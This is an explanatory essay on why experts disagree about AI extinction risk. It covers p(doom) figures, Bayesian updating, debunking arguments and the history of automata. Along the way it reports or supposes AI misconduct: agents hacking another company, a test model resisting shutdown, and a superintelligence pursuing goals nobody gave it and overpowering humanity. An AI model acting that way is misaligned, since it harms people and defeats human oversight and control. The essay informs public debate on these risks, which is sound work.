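# Why some people expect AI catastrophe and others do not: psychology, worldview and the history of technology

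## The two sides and what they disagree about

Researchers, company heads and writers have argued for about two decades over whether artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and they still disagree. Until 2023 the dispute stayed mostly within computer science and a few online communities. That year OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI, began to warn publicly of the risk. The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before 2030.

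The two sides disagree about how likely AI is to cause an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The *concerned* give that outcome a substantial probability, and the *skeptical* give it a very low one. A person's estimate is half-jokingly called their *p(doom)*, a term that apparently began in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and AI.

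### How far apart the estimates are

One of the highest estimates of the risk comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies it. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) lists his estimate as more than 95%, without giving a time period. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that Yudkowsky told the newspaper columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI, a figure that covers only Roose's lifetime. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave no percentage in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (September 2026), but he called the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome".

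Evan Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on *alignment*, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. On 9 September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%, in a post that appears in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. In a second post, which HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduces, he says he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries instead about *superintelligence*, AI that outthinks the most capable humans, arising once AI systems improve themselves.

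Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is at the other end. In April 2024 he put the risk below 0.01%, lower than the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. At the end of September 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all", but he gave no number.

Many informed people fall in between. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within a hundred years. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

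These figures are answers to different questions. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up" its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that AI would take over. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, includes deliberate misuse by people in his 10 to 25%. In June 2024 Hinton gave more than 50% as his own impression, and 10 to 20% after allowing for the opinions of others. Amadori and colleagues list only 50% for Hinton and 0% for LeCun, which makes the gap between the two men look clearer than it is in their own statements.

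Some critics would rather have no numbers. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that giving a probability implies expertise, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Hinton partly agrees. In an interview reported in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he said "Nobody knows how to estimate it," but added that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. The objection also applies to very low estimates. Nobody can check a figure below 0.01% either, and it implies far more confidence than "above 10%" does. The numbers are best read as rough reports of how sure people are.

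### Three questions inside one number

A single p(doom) combines answers to three questions: whether AI far more capable than people will come soon, whether it would be dangerous unless somebody first solves a hard technical problem, and whether society would notice trouble early and contain it. Catastrophe in the near future requires the first two answers to be yes and the third to be no. Bengio's estimate of about 20%, from July 2023, had roughly this structure. He gave a 50% chance to AI reaching human level within a decade, and somewhat more than 50% to AI or people then turning the technology against humanity at scale. Skeptics have so little in common because these probabilities are multiplied. Someone confident enough of a reassuring answer to any one question will put the overall risk close to zero, whatever they think about the other two.

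Both sides accept some of the facts on the first question. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that by September 2026, AI *agents* (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could research a market, compare insurance plans, contact suppliers and negotiate contracts, though they still made errors. AI systems had solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and helped scientists design new viruses. That summer, about 700 agents inside OpenAI had also hacked into another company.

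People extrapolate from this very differently. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, quoted in Business Today's *Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing*, Amodei writes that he suspects AI able to do "most or all jobs" will arrive in much less than five years. LeCun thinks that enlarging today's language models will never produce human-level intelligence, because they have no understanding of the physical world. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), denies that intelligence is one quantity that can be extrapolated from animals through humans to machines. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander's reply relies only on the ordinary sense of "intelligent". He says that GPT-6 is more intelligent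 than GPT-3 in that sense, and that if this continues, some later model will surpass humans.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is worried about AI even though he starts from a premise close to Pinker's. He wrote in September 2026, as quoted by CBS News, that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence. He concluded that AI will be very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match them all. Pinker may well be right that intelligence has no single scale, but AI could still be dangerous.

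LeCun is also skeptical on the second question, for a separate reason. He thinks the urge to dominate is a product of human evolution and does not follow from intelligence, according to a French summary of his views, *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026). In a 2023 exchange translated in Genbeta's *Es debatir sobre el sexo de los ángeles*, he granted that superintelligent machines would need aligning with human values, but he did not think this would be so hard, or that getting it slightly wrong once would doom everyone.

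Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon. He is much less skeptical about the danger. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as calling Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside the leading companies "disconcerting (and plausible)".

The opposite combination is common among people who build AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta both wrote in mid-2025 that superintelligence was coming within reach, and both want it. Altman named solving alignment as the first step, but a review in the magazine The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* (2025), found nothing in his essay to suggest that OpenAI would do this before building superintelligence. The review also reports that some builders go further and would consider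 the replacement of humanity by "superior" AIs a good outcome. Forecasts would not settle the disagreement with these builders, because it is about values.

Amadori and colleagues, who work at two organisations on the concerned side, ControlAI and Conjecture, sort expert opinion into three "doctrines" along similar lines. Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect superintelligence soon and think humanity will lose control of it. Adherents of the dominance doctrine also expect superintelligence soon but trust its operators to stay in control, so they fear the wrong country building it first. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work but leave states and economies recognisable. The scheme helps show that a general who wants to win an AI race and an activist who wants to stop it may hold nearly the same view of the technology. It helps less with the third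 question, whether institutions would react in time.

The reviewer in The Argument is pessimistic about that one, noting that people already paste AI output into their computers and run it unsupervised. Kraus is more hopeful. He argues that job losses, scams and smaller disasters could alarm the public well before any superintelligence exists, and that governments might respond. Supporters of the "normal technology" view are more hopeful still, and expect AI to spread over decades under human control, much as electricity did.

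### Doomers and skeptics

In the 2000s, people on internet forums about oil depletion used *doomer* for those who expected industrial society to collapse. The word later spread to arguments about climate, and then to AI. Yudkowsky gave people some reason to use the label on 1 April 2022, when he announced, ostensibly as an April Fools' joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", since humanity was not going to solve alignment. Many of the concerned reject the word because it suggests near certainty or resignation. Hubinger expresses neither, since his estimate is compatible with humanity probably surviving and his job is to improve the chances.

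The label also obscures a quarrel within the concerned side, which The Argument's reviewer likens to the dislike between progressive and centrist Democrats. One faction wants to study AI systems as they grow stronger, audit the companies, and back tougher regulation if the frightening predictions hold up. Yudkowsky's faction wants to ban AI development now. They reason that a plane with an even chance of crashing should be grounded before anyone runs tests on it.

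*Skeptic* is no more precise. It covers Marcus, who doubts that the capability will come soon, and LeCun, who also doubts that it would be dangerous. People also apply the word to critics who think extinction is the wrong question to ask, and who may therefore have no p(doom) to report. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that otherwise they resemble religious arguments. An essay in the British magazine Prospect quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as saying that rules built around "a future fantasy" distract from governing existing technology. The essayist lists disinformation, lost jobs and the power of AI companies among AI's real dangers.

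### The two cases

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the concerned position in its strongest form in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems rather than writing them line by line. An algorithm adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave in new circumstances. Training a system to succeed also trains it to want things, in the sense that a chess program "wants" to keep its queen. What it comes to want may differ from what its makers rewarded, just as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. A superintelligence with such goals would kill people without needing to hate them, as a side effect of the energy and materials that almost any large project takes. People could no more fight back than cavalry from 1825 could defeat a modern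 army, because the machine would think faster, copy itself in minutes and find strategies that no human had imagined. Engineers could not rely on trial and error either, because safety methods that worked on systems too weak to kill everyone would get their first real test on a system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to halt the research.

The skeptics have no single book of this kind, so this account of their case draws on several people. LeCun expects machine intelligence to reach the level of a rat and then a dog before it reaches ours, which would give engineers time to study each stage. They would build machines around set objectives with guardrails, and would have no reason to add a drive for power. Kraus says evolution is a poor guide because no engineer was there to pause it, run tests and make changes. Skeptics also distinguish intelligence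 from power. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that making a virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. An AI trying to take over would have to overcome such obstacles while billions of people, and perhaps billions of other AI systems, opposed it. Skeptics add that cheaper programs could check its outputs for signs of plotting. LeCun expects people to make AI safe as they did cars and aircraft, by building it, seeing it fail and repairing the faults. He expects the early failures to be small enough to survive and alarming enough to prompt a response.

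Much of the disagreement depends on whether there is a sharp break between AI systems weak enough to study safely and the first one strong enough to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires such a break, and Kraus finds that they never make clear why they expect it. The skeptics' argument requires that there be no such break, which they haven't shown either. Kraus thinks it "far too early for skeptics to declare victory".

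The reviewer in The Argument thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about whether anyone can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. The book assumes that nobody can, but barely defends this premise. Many people picture a much better ChatGPT, which answers questions and has no goals of its own. Such a system may be possible in principle, but companies are spending billions of dollars on agents that act independently, so the safer design would have to outcompete the products they are trying to sell.

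### Probability, odds and likelihood ratios

A little arithmetic helps in judging how evidence ought to move people who start this far apart. The *odds* of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

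new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose one person gives a 10% probability to the claim that advanced AI would be dangerous by default, and another gives it 1%. In a test, a model then tries to avoid being switched off. Both people agree that this result had a 60% chance of occurring if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false (the numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 3, so each person's odds triple. The first person moves from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%, and the second from 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to 22. The first person's odds were 11 times the second's before the test and are still 11 times the second's after it. Evidence whose strength both people accept multiplies both sets of odds by the same factor, so it cannot change that ratio.

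The two sides often disagree about how strong the evidence is. LeCun said the agents behind the summer's hacking incident were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly designed containment. A person who reads the imaginary test that way might expect the result 60% of the time whether or not advanced AI is dangerous by default. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the result should not change that person's view.

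If Yudkowsky's 95% and LeCun's 0.01% answer the same question, their odds are 19 to 1 and 1 to 9,999, which differ by a factor of about 190,000. A person would need about eleven independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the test in the example, to move from the lower figure to the higher.

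## What a psychological explanation of a belief can show

When more evidence fails to close a gap this wide, people often stop answering their opponents and start explaining them. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for instance, accounts for some of the alarm by the motives of those who raise it, and the concerned say similar things about people whose fortunes depend on AI. Such an account is a *debunking explanation* if its purpose is to lower confidence in the belief. It relies on a short argument:

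1. Some cause X produced the person's belief.
2. X would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief lacks support.

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, the philosopher Guy Kahane (2011) calls a cause of the kind in step 2 "off track". He mainly discusses moral belief, but he thinks the argument has the same form on any subject. In his simplest example, someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Most real cases are less random. A doting mother, for example, would admire her son's behaviour just as much if he had done the opposite. Once she realises this, she can no longer treat her admiration as a sign that he behaved well.

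Showing that a belief came from something unrelated to the truth can undermine its support, but the belief may still be true, just as an answer chosen by coin toss may be right. Kahane adds that discrediting a belief does not justify the opposite belief. If someone proved that Yudkowsky's 95% came entirely from his temperament, LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% would still need evidence. A listener would just have to stop counting Yudkowsky's number as evidence and rely on whatever else they knew.

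Steps 1 and 2 are both harder to establish than they look. The proposed cause is usually a guess. Kahane complains that writers in the humanities often propose a surprising origin for a view, treat the proposal as fact, and then declare the view discredited. He mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Even a correct diagnosis might not be enough, because every belief has some causes that have nothing to do with its truth. With more musical talent, Einstein might never have taken up physics, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. To discredit a belief, the irrelevant cause has to explain it so fully that the evidence played no part.

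Step 2 fails when a bad motive leads somebody to a good argument. Suppose a film about murderous robots frightens a boy, and he spends the next twenty years studying machine learning to find out whether he was right to be afraid. The film explains why he took up the question, but his present view may depend on what he learned. Kahane distinguishes this from rationalisation, where the person also chooses reasons to suit the motive. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, though it helps to know whether the person has ever changed sides. Yudkowsky has, and the journalist Jesse Singal describes him in *Will AI Kill You?* as a defector from the optimists' camp. Anyone who attributes his pessimism to a gloomy temperament must also explain his earlier optimism.

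### The genetic fallacy and Bulverism

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, Jong and Visala ask whether debunking arguments against religion always commit this fallacy, since they seem to confuse how people came to a belief with what justifies it. On Kahane's account, a debunking argument can avoid the fallacy if the debunker establishes both premises.

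In a 1941 essay, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis coined the word *Bulverism* for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining his error instead of refuting him. He named it after an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone. In a line quoted in A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says the Bulverist tries to show that the other man "has causes and not reasons", while "we" have reasons and not causes.

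Lewis's alternative was to check whether a belief is correct before asking why someone holds it. If a man thinks he has a large bank balance, we have to go through his accounts to find out whether this is wishful thinking. We can't find out by studying his psychology. If his arithmetic is wrong, it may then be worth asking why he made the mistake.

This advice works well for the arguments about AI. Anyone can examine Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training gives machines goals nobody chose, or LeCun's claim that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution, without knowing anything about the three men. It works less well for a p(doom), because the last step from the arguments to a number is a matter of judgement. Kahane thinks the origins of a moral belief matter most when people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition. The same is plausibly true of p(doom) estimates, so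 a debunking explanation casts more doubt on the estimates than on the arguments.

### Disagreement between equally informed people

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* when they regard each other as equally intelligent, careful and well informed on a question. They have argued about whether a disagreement between such peers itself gives either of them a reason to revise their view.

Christensen (2007) argues in *Epistemology of Disagreement* that learning that an equally reliable person disagrees should usually change one's confidence in a belief. In one example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Christensen says each should now treat the two answers as roughly equally likely. He says something similar about a weather forecaster who gives rain a 55% chance and then learns that an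 equally good colleague, working from the same data, gives it 45%. The forecaster can't fairly conclude that the colleague made a mistake because the data support 55%, since the colleague could make the same argument for 45%. Christensen's rule is to look for the best explanation of the disagreement without using the reasoning that is in dispute. The closer one's own error comes to being as good an explanation as the other person's, the further one should move toward the other person's view.

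The rule leaves some room for psychology. If a friend insists that her child is the best violinist in the school, Christensen allows a listener to discount her opinion, because parents in general overrate their children. People knew that before this argument began, and it doesn't depend on how well this child plays. A psychological explanation could likewise justify discounting the views of the concerned or the skeptical if it relied on an equally well-established tendency. A tendency of people who work on AI to exaggerate its power might qualify, but nobody can establish it by citing what those people now say about superintelligence, because the dispute is about whether those claims are exaggerated.

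Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends a similar position, the *equal weight view*, with an example about horse racing. Two people who think themselves equally good judges watch a long series of races and often disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right each time, after enough disagreements that person could be almost certain of being the better judge, without checking any of the results. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that each should think the other equally likely to be right, unless the circumstances favour one of them, for example if the day was hot and one of them can't think straight in hot weather.

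Elga calls one objection to this advice the problem of spinelessness: anyone who follows it will have to give up every controversial opinion they hold. He answers with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls, whether rights are basic to ethics, and when doctors may withhold treatment from dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and doesn't count her as a peer on that subject, however clever and well informed Beth is.

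Yudkowsky and LeCun are in much the same position, since they also disagree about most of the related questions, such as how hard it would be to align a capable machine. Judging by his own views, neither has much reason to give the other's estimate equal weight. Elga's answer therefore explains how the two can stay far apart without either being irrational. Uncomfortably, it also lets each side defer only to people who already agree with it on most things. Elga even says that if a friend has been wrong often enough about related questions, her disagreement should make one more confident. Readers who have not made up their minds about the related questions can't dismiss either man's estimate on these grounds, and should give some weight to both.

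Elga later conceded, in *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2010), that a rule of always moving toward the other person's view can produce incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself, and he exempted that subject from the rule.

### When motives matter

Motives matter when a listener has to take somebody's word for something. If an expert says only that she has seen enough to be alarmed, the listener has to ask how likely she would be to say so if there were nothing to worry about. The likelihood ratio compares this probability with the probability that she would say so if the danger were real.

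Suppose a listener gives some danger a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The first expert sounds the alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it is not. Her likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4, so her alarm moves the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. The second expert also sounds the alarm 80% of the time if the danger is real, but 70% of the time if it is not. Her likelihood ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, so her alarm raises the probability from 10% to only about 11%.

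Both experts are equally likely to warn of a real danger. But the second expert's warning is nearly useless as evidence, because she would probably have given it even if there were no danger. She may be honest and just anxious by nature. Her motives and habits also don't affect whether any argument she gives is valid.

Reassurance works the same way. Suppose an executive with a fortune in AI shares warns people 15% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not, and otherwise tells them to relax. If a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, the executive's reassurance lowers that estimate only to about 9%. A warning from him would raise it to 25%, because he rarely gives one without cause.

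Listeners can treat several warnings as separate pieces of evidence only if the people giving them reached their views independently. If ten colleagues persuaded one another of a view, their agreement is closer to one warning than to ten. Elga thinks people should let 99 peers outweigh their own judgement, provided the 99 assessed the question independently.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a Cambridge-trained mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the stage when a model learns general abilities from vast amounts of data. His post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

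Coxon expected people to question his motives, and wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Some people suspect that AI companies talk up the danger to advertise the power of their products, and outsiders can partly check this in his case. He told the news site Axios that he left Anthropic after four months and that employees must stay six before they own any of their shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That rules out one motive, but he may have had others, and good motives would not make him right about AI.

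Coxon is a good witness to what his colleagues believe. According to The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* adds that he heard people at Anthropic call the next year or two "crunch time". Hubinger, who still works there, backed him up: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

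Coxon's resignation is decent evidence that the fear inside the companies is sincere, but much weaker evidence that it is justified. He appealed mainly to progress that "we have all witnessed", and he told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to win might do later.

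Hubinger's reply may have been the more informative of the two. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. He runs that work, so he is in a position to know. Such an admission from a senior employee is also awkward for a company that sells itself on safety, so it is more like a warning from an executive than one from an expert who always gives warnings.

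Cal Newport, a computer scientist and prominent skeptic, offered a different explanation of such warnings in The New York Times. He argued that AI leaders who talk in apocalyptic terms have not necessarily seen evidence that others lack. They talk, he wrote, as *rationalists* always have. Rationalists belong to a movement that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better, and they take it for granted that AI will transform the world. Singal, who says he is friendly with some of these people and may be biased, treats Newport's explanation as a case of the "Weirdo Argument", in which critics dismiss worried people for being odd. He is right that the sex parties in some rationalist circles have no bearing on whether superintelligence is dangerous. But Newport has a fair point about testimony. If rationalists would sound the alarm whatever they had seen, they resemble the second expert, and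 listeners should discount their warnings while still answering their arguments. A description of their culture can't establish how closely they resemble that expert.

Newport contrasts the rationalists with calmer figures, such as Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal replies that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic. Huang's calm should therefore not reassure anyone very much.

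In his Prospect essay, the science writer Philip Ball objects to the presumption that people who build AI must know best. He finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation set off such a panic when the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published the same warning in 2014, and is dismayed that so few journalists asked where the claims came from. When Hinton defended Hubinger's figure on the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter could only answer "Wow. Oh my god." Ball also cites the linguist Emily Bender, who complains about whom journalists treat as experts. They listen credulously to insiders who promote AI or fear it, but put critics in the "sceptics box".

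Ball is right that being able to train AI models doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on civilisation. His point that the warnings are old also matters, since repeating a claim to a larger audience does not make it more probable. But LeCun builds AI too, so if building it confers no special authority on this question, his reassurance loses weight along with Hinton's warning. Ball also says that Silicon Valley cultivated a myth of super-smart men and now seems to believe it. That is also a debunking explanation and needs as much evidence as any other.

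### Three tests

A story about why people hold a view should lower confidence in the view only if it passes three tests.

1. Has anybody measured the cause? A survey might find that the concerned are more anxious than the skeptical, or that people with AI shares worry less. Without something of that kind, the explanation is a guess about strangers.
2. Is the cause independent of the truth? Suppose people become more worried the more they read about AI. The reading may have drawn them into a gloomy community, but it is also how they would find out about a real danger. The finding alone would not discredit their worry.
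3. Does the explanation apply to both sides? Anyone who puts Huang's calm down to money should also ask who pays the researchers who warn about AI, and anyone who blames alarm on the rationalists' shared assumptions should look for shared assumptions among the skeptics.

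## The appeal of building machines that act on their own

Fascination with machines that act on their own may influence both people who expect AI catastrophe and people who do not. The appeal is that something people made can move, decide or learn without them. A clock also runs by itself, but the clockmaker knows in advance everything it will do. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play draughts better than he could. Many people find that thrilling, and the same people could also find it alarming.

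Some critics say that people who build AI are too fascinated by it to see the danger. Others say that people who worry about AI are just as fascinated, and fear it only because they have such a high opinion of what it can do.

### Automata, the golem and Frankenstein

Craftsmen were making machines that seemed to act on their own long before computers. In 1739 the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that flapped its wings, ate grain and appeared to digest it, though he had loaded the droppings beforehand. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen showed the court in Vienna a chess-playing automaton that beat most of its opponents for decades. A human player hidden in the cabinet chose its moves. Pamela McCorduck, in *Machines Who Think* (1979), argues that AI is the latest and most successful instance of a long Western tradition of attempts, some real and some literary, to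 create such machines.

The golem is the most famous of the artificial beings in literature. In the familiar version of this Jewish legend, a rabbi of Prague shapes a man out of clay and brings him to life by writing a sacred word on his forehead. The golem works as his servant and then runs out of control. But according to Brian Lancaster's research, cited in Musa Giuliano's *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the first golems were not slaves and did not threaten their makers. Lancaster thinks storytellers added both ideas later, as attitudes to modern science changed. Gershom Scholem, a historian of Jewish mysticism, held that people traditionally made golems for a psychic rather than a practical purpose.

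In the golem tradition, fascination with artificial beings seems to be older than fear of them. The golem is therefore a poor example of an ancient, reflexive fear of rebellious creations that AI merely sets off. The Greek myths that people cite beside it are not much better. Icarus's wings, for example, never turn against him, and he dies because he flies too high.

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature turns on his maker only after Victor Frankenstein has fled from him in disgust and everyone else has driven him away. A reader can conclude that nobody should make such a creature, or that whoever makes one should look after it, and people can draw the same two conclusions about AI.

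Some founders of AI knew the golem as family lore. Marvin Minsky and Joel Moses of MIT told McCorduck that they had grown up hearing they were descended from the rabbi of Prague, though they doubted that this had influenced them much. Science fiction probably influenced them more. Minsky said that after reading a robot story by Isaac Asimov in 1942 he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". When Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon University, science fiction came up in nearly every conversation, usually without his prompting, but few of the researchers thought that their work came directly from it.

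### Why anyone would want to build a mind

McCorduck collected the explanations that "armchair psychologists" had offered for the motives of the scientists who met at Dartmouth College in 1956 and gave AI its name. One was that the scientists wanted to be like gods. Another was that they wanted to have offspring without a woman or, in a Freudian variant, to cleanse procreation of sex. A third was that they wanted to split off a double of themselves that would carry away the evil in their souls and leave the good behind.

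She preferred the most obvious explanation, that they wanted to understand the mind. Anyone who can build a working model of intelligence must know a good deal about it, and she thought understanding the mind was one of the most exciting problems people have ever had. Solving it would show how mind and body are related, after two thousand years of failed attempts, and would make human beings part of nature instead of separate from it. The model would also be useful, since a thinking machine would amplify human reason as other machines have amplified physical abilities.

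Her explanation has the advantage that builders themselves give it, whereas nobody has measured whether computer scientists wish for motherless children. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told Business Insider that a book by Douglas Hofstadter drew him to the subject in high school. He compared the question of how to build an intelligent machine to the mystery of how the universe began. Hinton took his first degree in experimental psychology and worked on neural networks because he wanted to know how the brain learns.

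Some evidence does support the grander motives. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts that people will merge with their machines, approvingly quotes the view that "playing God" is the highest expression of human nature. The motive matters because someone who wants to understand minds can discover that an artificial one would be dangerous and still have got what he wanted, while someone who wants to be a god has a reason to avoid investigating the danger.

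The LessWrong post *Why do some people invest much of their energy trying to discover* lists about forty reasons for wanting to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. They include a salary, prestige, the company of other researchers, having a machine as a friend, and the thought that somebody will build it anyway. The writer asks which are the real reasons, and commenters suggest more but provide no data.

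No large survey seems to have asked AI researchers why they took up the work. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. They asked 303 researchers in AI and neighbouring fields about their goals and let them choose more than one. Of these, 72.5% aimed to add to scientific knowledge, 58.1% to make practically useful technology, and only 16.2% to create intelligent technology. They suspect that even the last figure is too high, because people interested in intelligence were more likely to answer. Knowing researchers' goals also doesn't fully explain their motives, since one person may aim to add to knowledge out of curiosity and another out of ambition.

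Vael Gates came closer to the right question in 2022 in *Interviews*, a set of 97 conversations with AI researchers. Gates asked some early interviewees what motivated them psychologically, and 22 gave some kind of answer, but the question was then dropped from the standard list.

### Wiener and the obedient machine

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. He described a less innocent attraction in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), which Musa Giuliano quotes at length. He wrote that "gadget worshippers" are impatient with human unpredictability. They choose meek subordinates and are delighted when a machine can take over some of their work, because it never talks back and needs no consideration.

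Wiener thought such people would be surprised, because a machine carries out the instruction and not the wish behind it. He compared this to magic in stories such as *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a family wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for their son's death. His own example was a machine that plays a war game. If its programmers define victory by the rules of the game and forget to require that their own side survive, the machine may win by sacrificing that side. He expected learning machines to be just as literal.

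Yudkowsky and Soares's argument derives from Wiener's, but the machine they describe develops goals that nobody gave it instead of doing exactly what it was told, as Wiener's does.

Allen Newell, who helped write two of the earliest AI programs, replied that Wiener and others had exaggerated the dangers and overstated how rigidly machines make decisions. Newell clearly felt the appeal himself, since he called computing "the technology of enchantment" and meant it literally. He has turned out to be partly right about rigidity, because a current language model can recognize that nobody wants £200 in exchange for a son's life. However, a model can recognize what people mean without being built to do it, so Wiener's warning still applies to the score that engineers use to train the model.

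Wanting a machine to obey also conflicts with wanting it to act on its own. Someone who wants both wants a machine that finds its own way to do exactly what they had in mind, and building one would require solving the alignment problem.

### "Technically sweet"

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning people's remarks into questions. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* reprints a conversation in which a patient tells ELIZA that it resembles the patient's father, and ELIZA asks what resemblance the patient sees.

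In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum described the *compulsive programmers* he had seen around computer laboratories, young men who sat at their terminals for twenty or thirty hours at a stretch and neglected food, sleep and washing. Unlike ordinary professionals, who use the computer to solve a problem, they used the problem as an excuse to be at the computer. Weizenbaum compared them to gamblers because they patched a failing program the way a gambler adjusts his system after a loss, without ever asking whether the whole approach was wrong. He thought the attraction was power, because a programmer makes the laws of a small world and controls it more completely than any emperor ever controlled an army.

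He did not say how many programmers were like this, and his description would fit someone writing payroll software as well as someone building a mind. It helps explain how a person can stop thinking about consequences, but not why one programmer believes that AI will kill everyone and another does not.

The best-known description of this state of mind comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. "When you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it," he told a government hearing in 1954, adding that you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He was explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. He had opposed a crash programme to build one in 1949, when the available design was clumsy. By 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a design so elegant that he no longer thought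 one could argue against going ahead.

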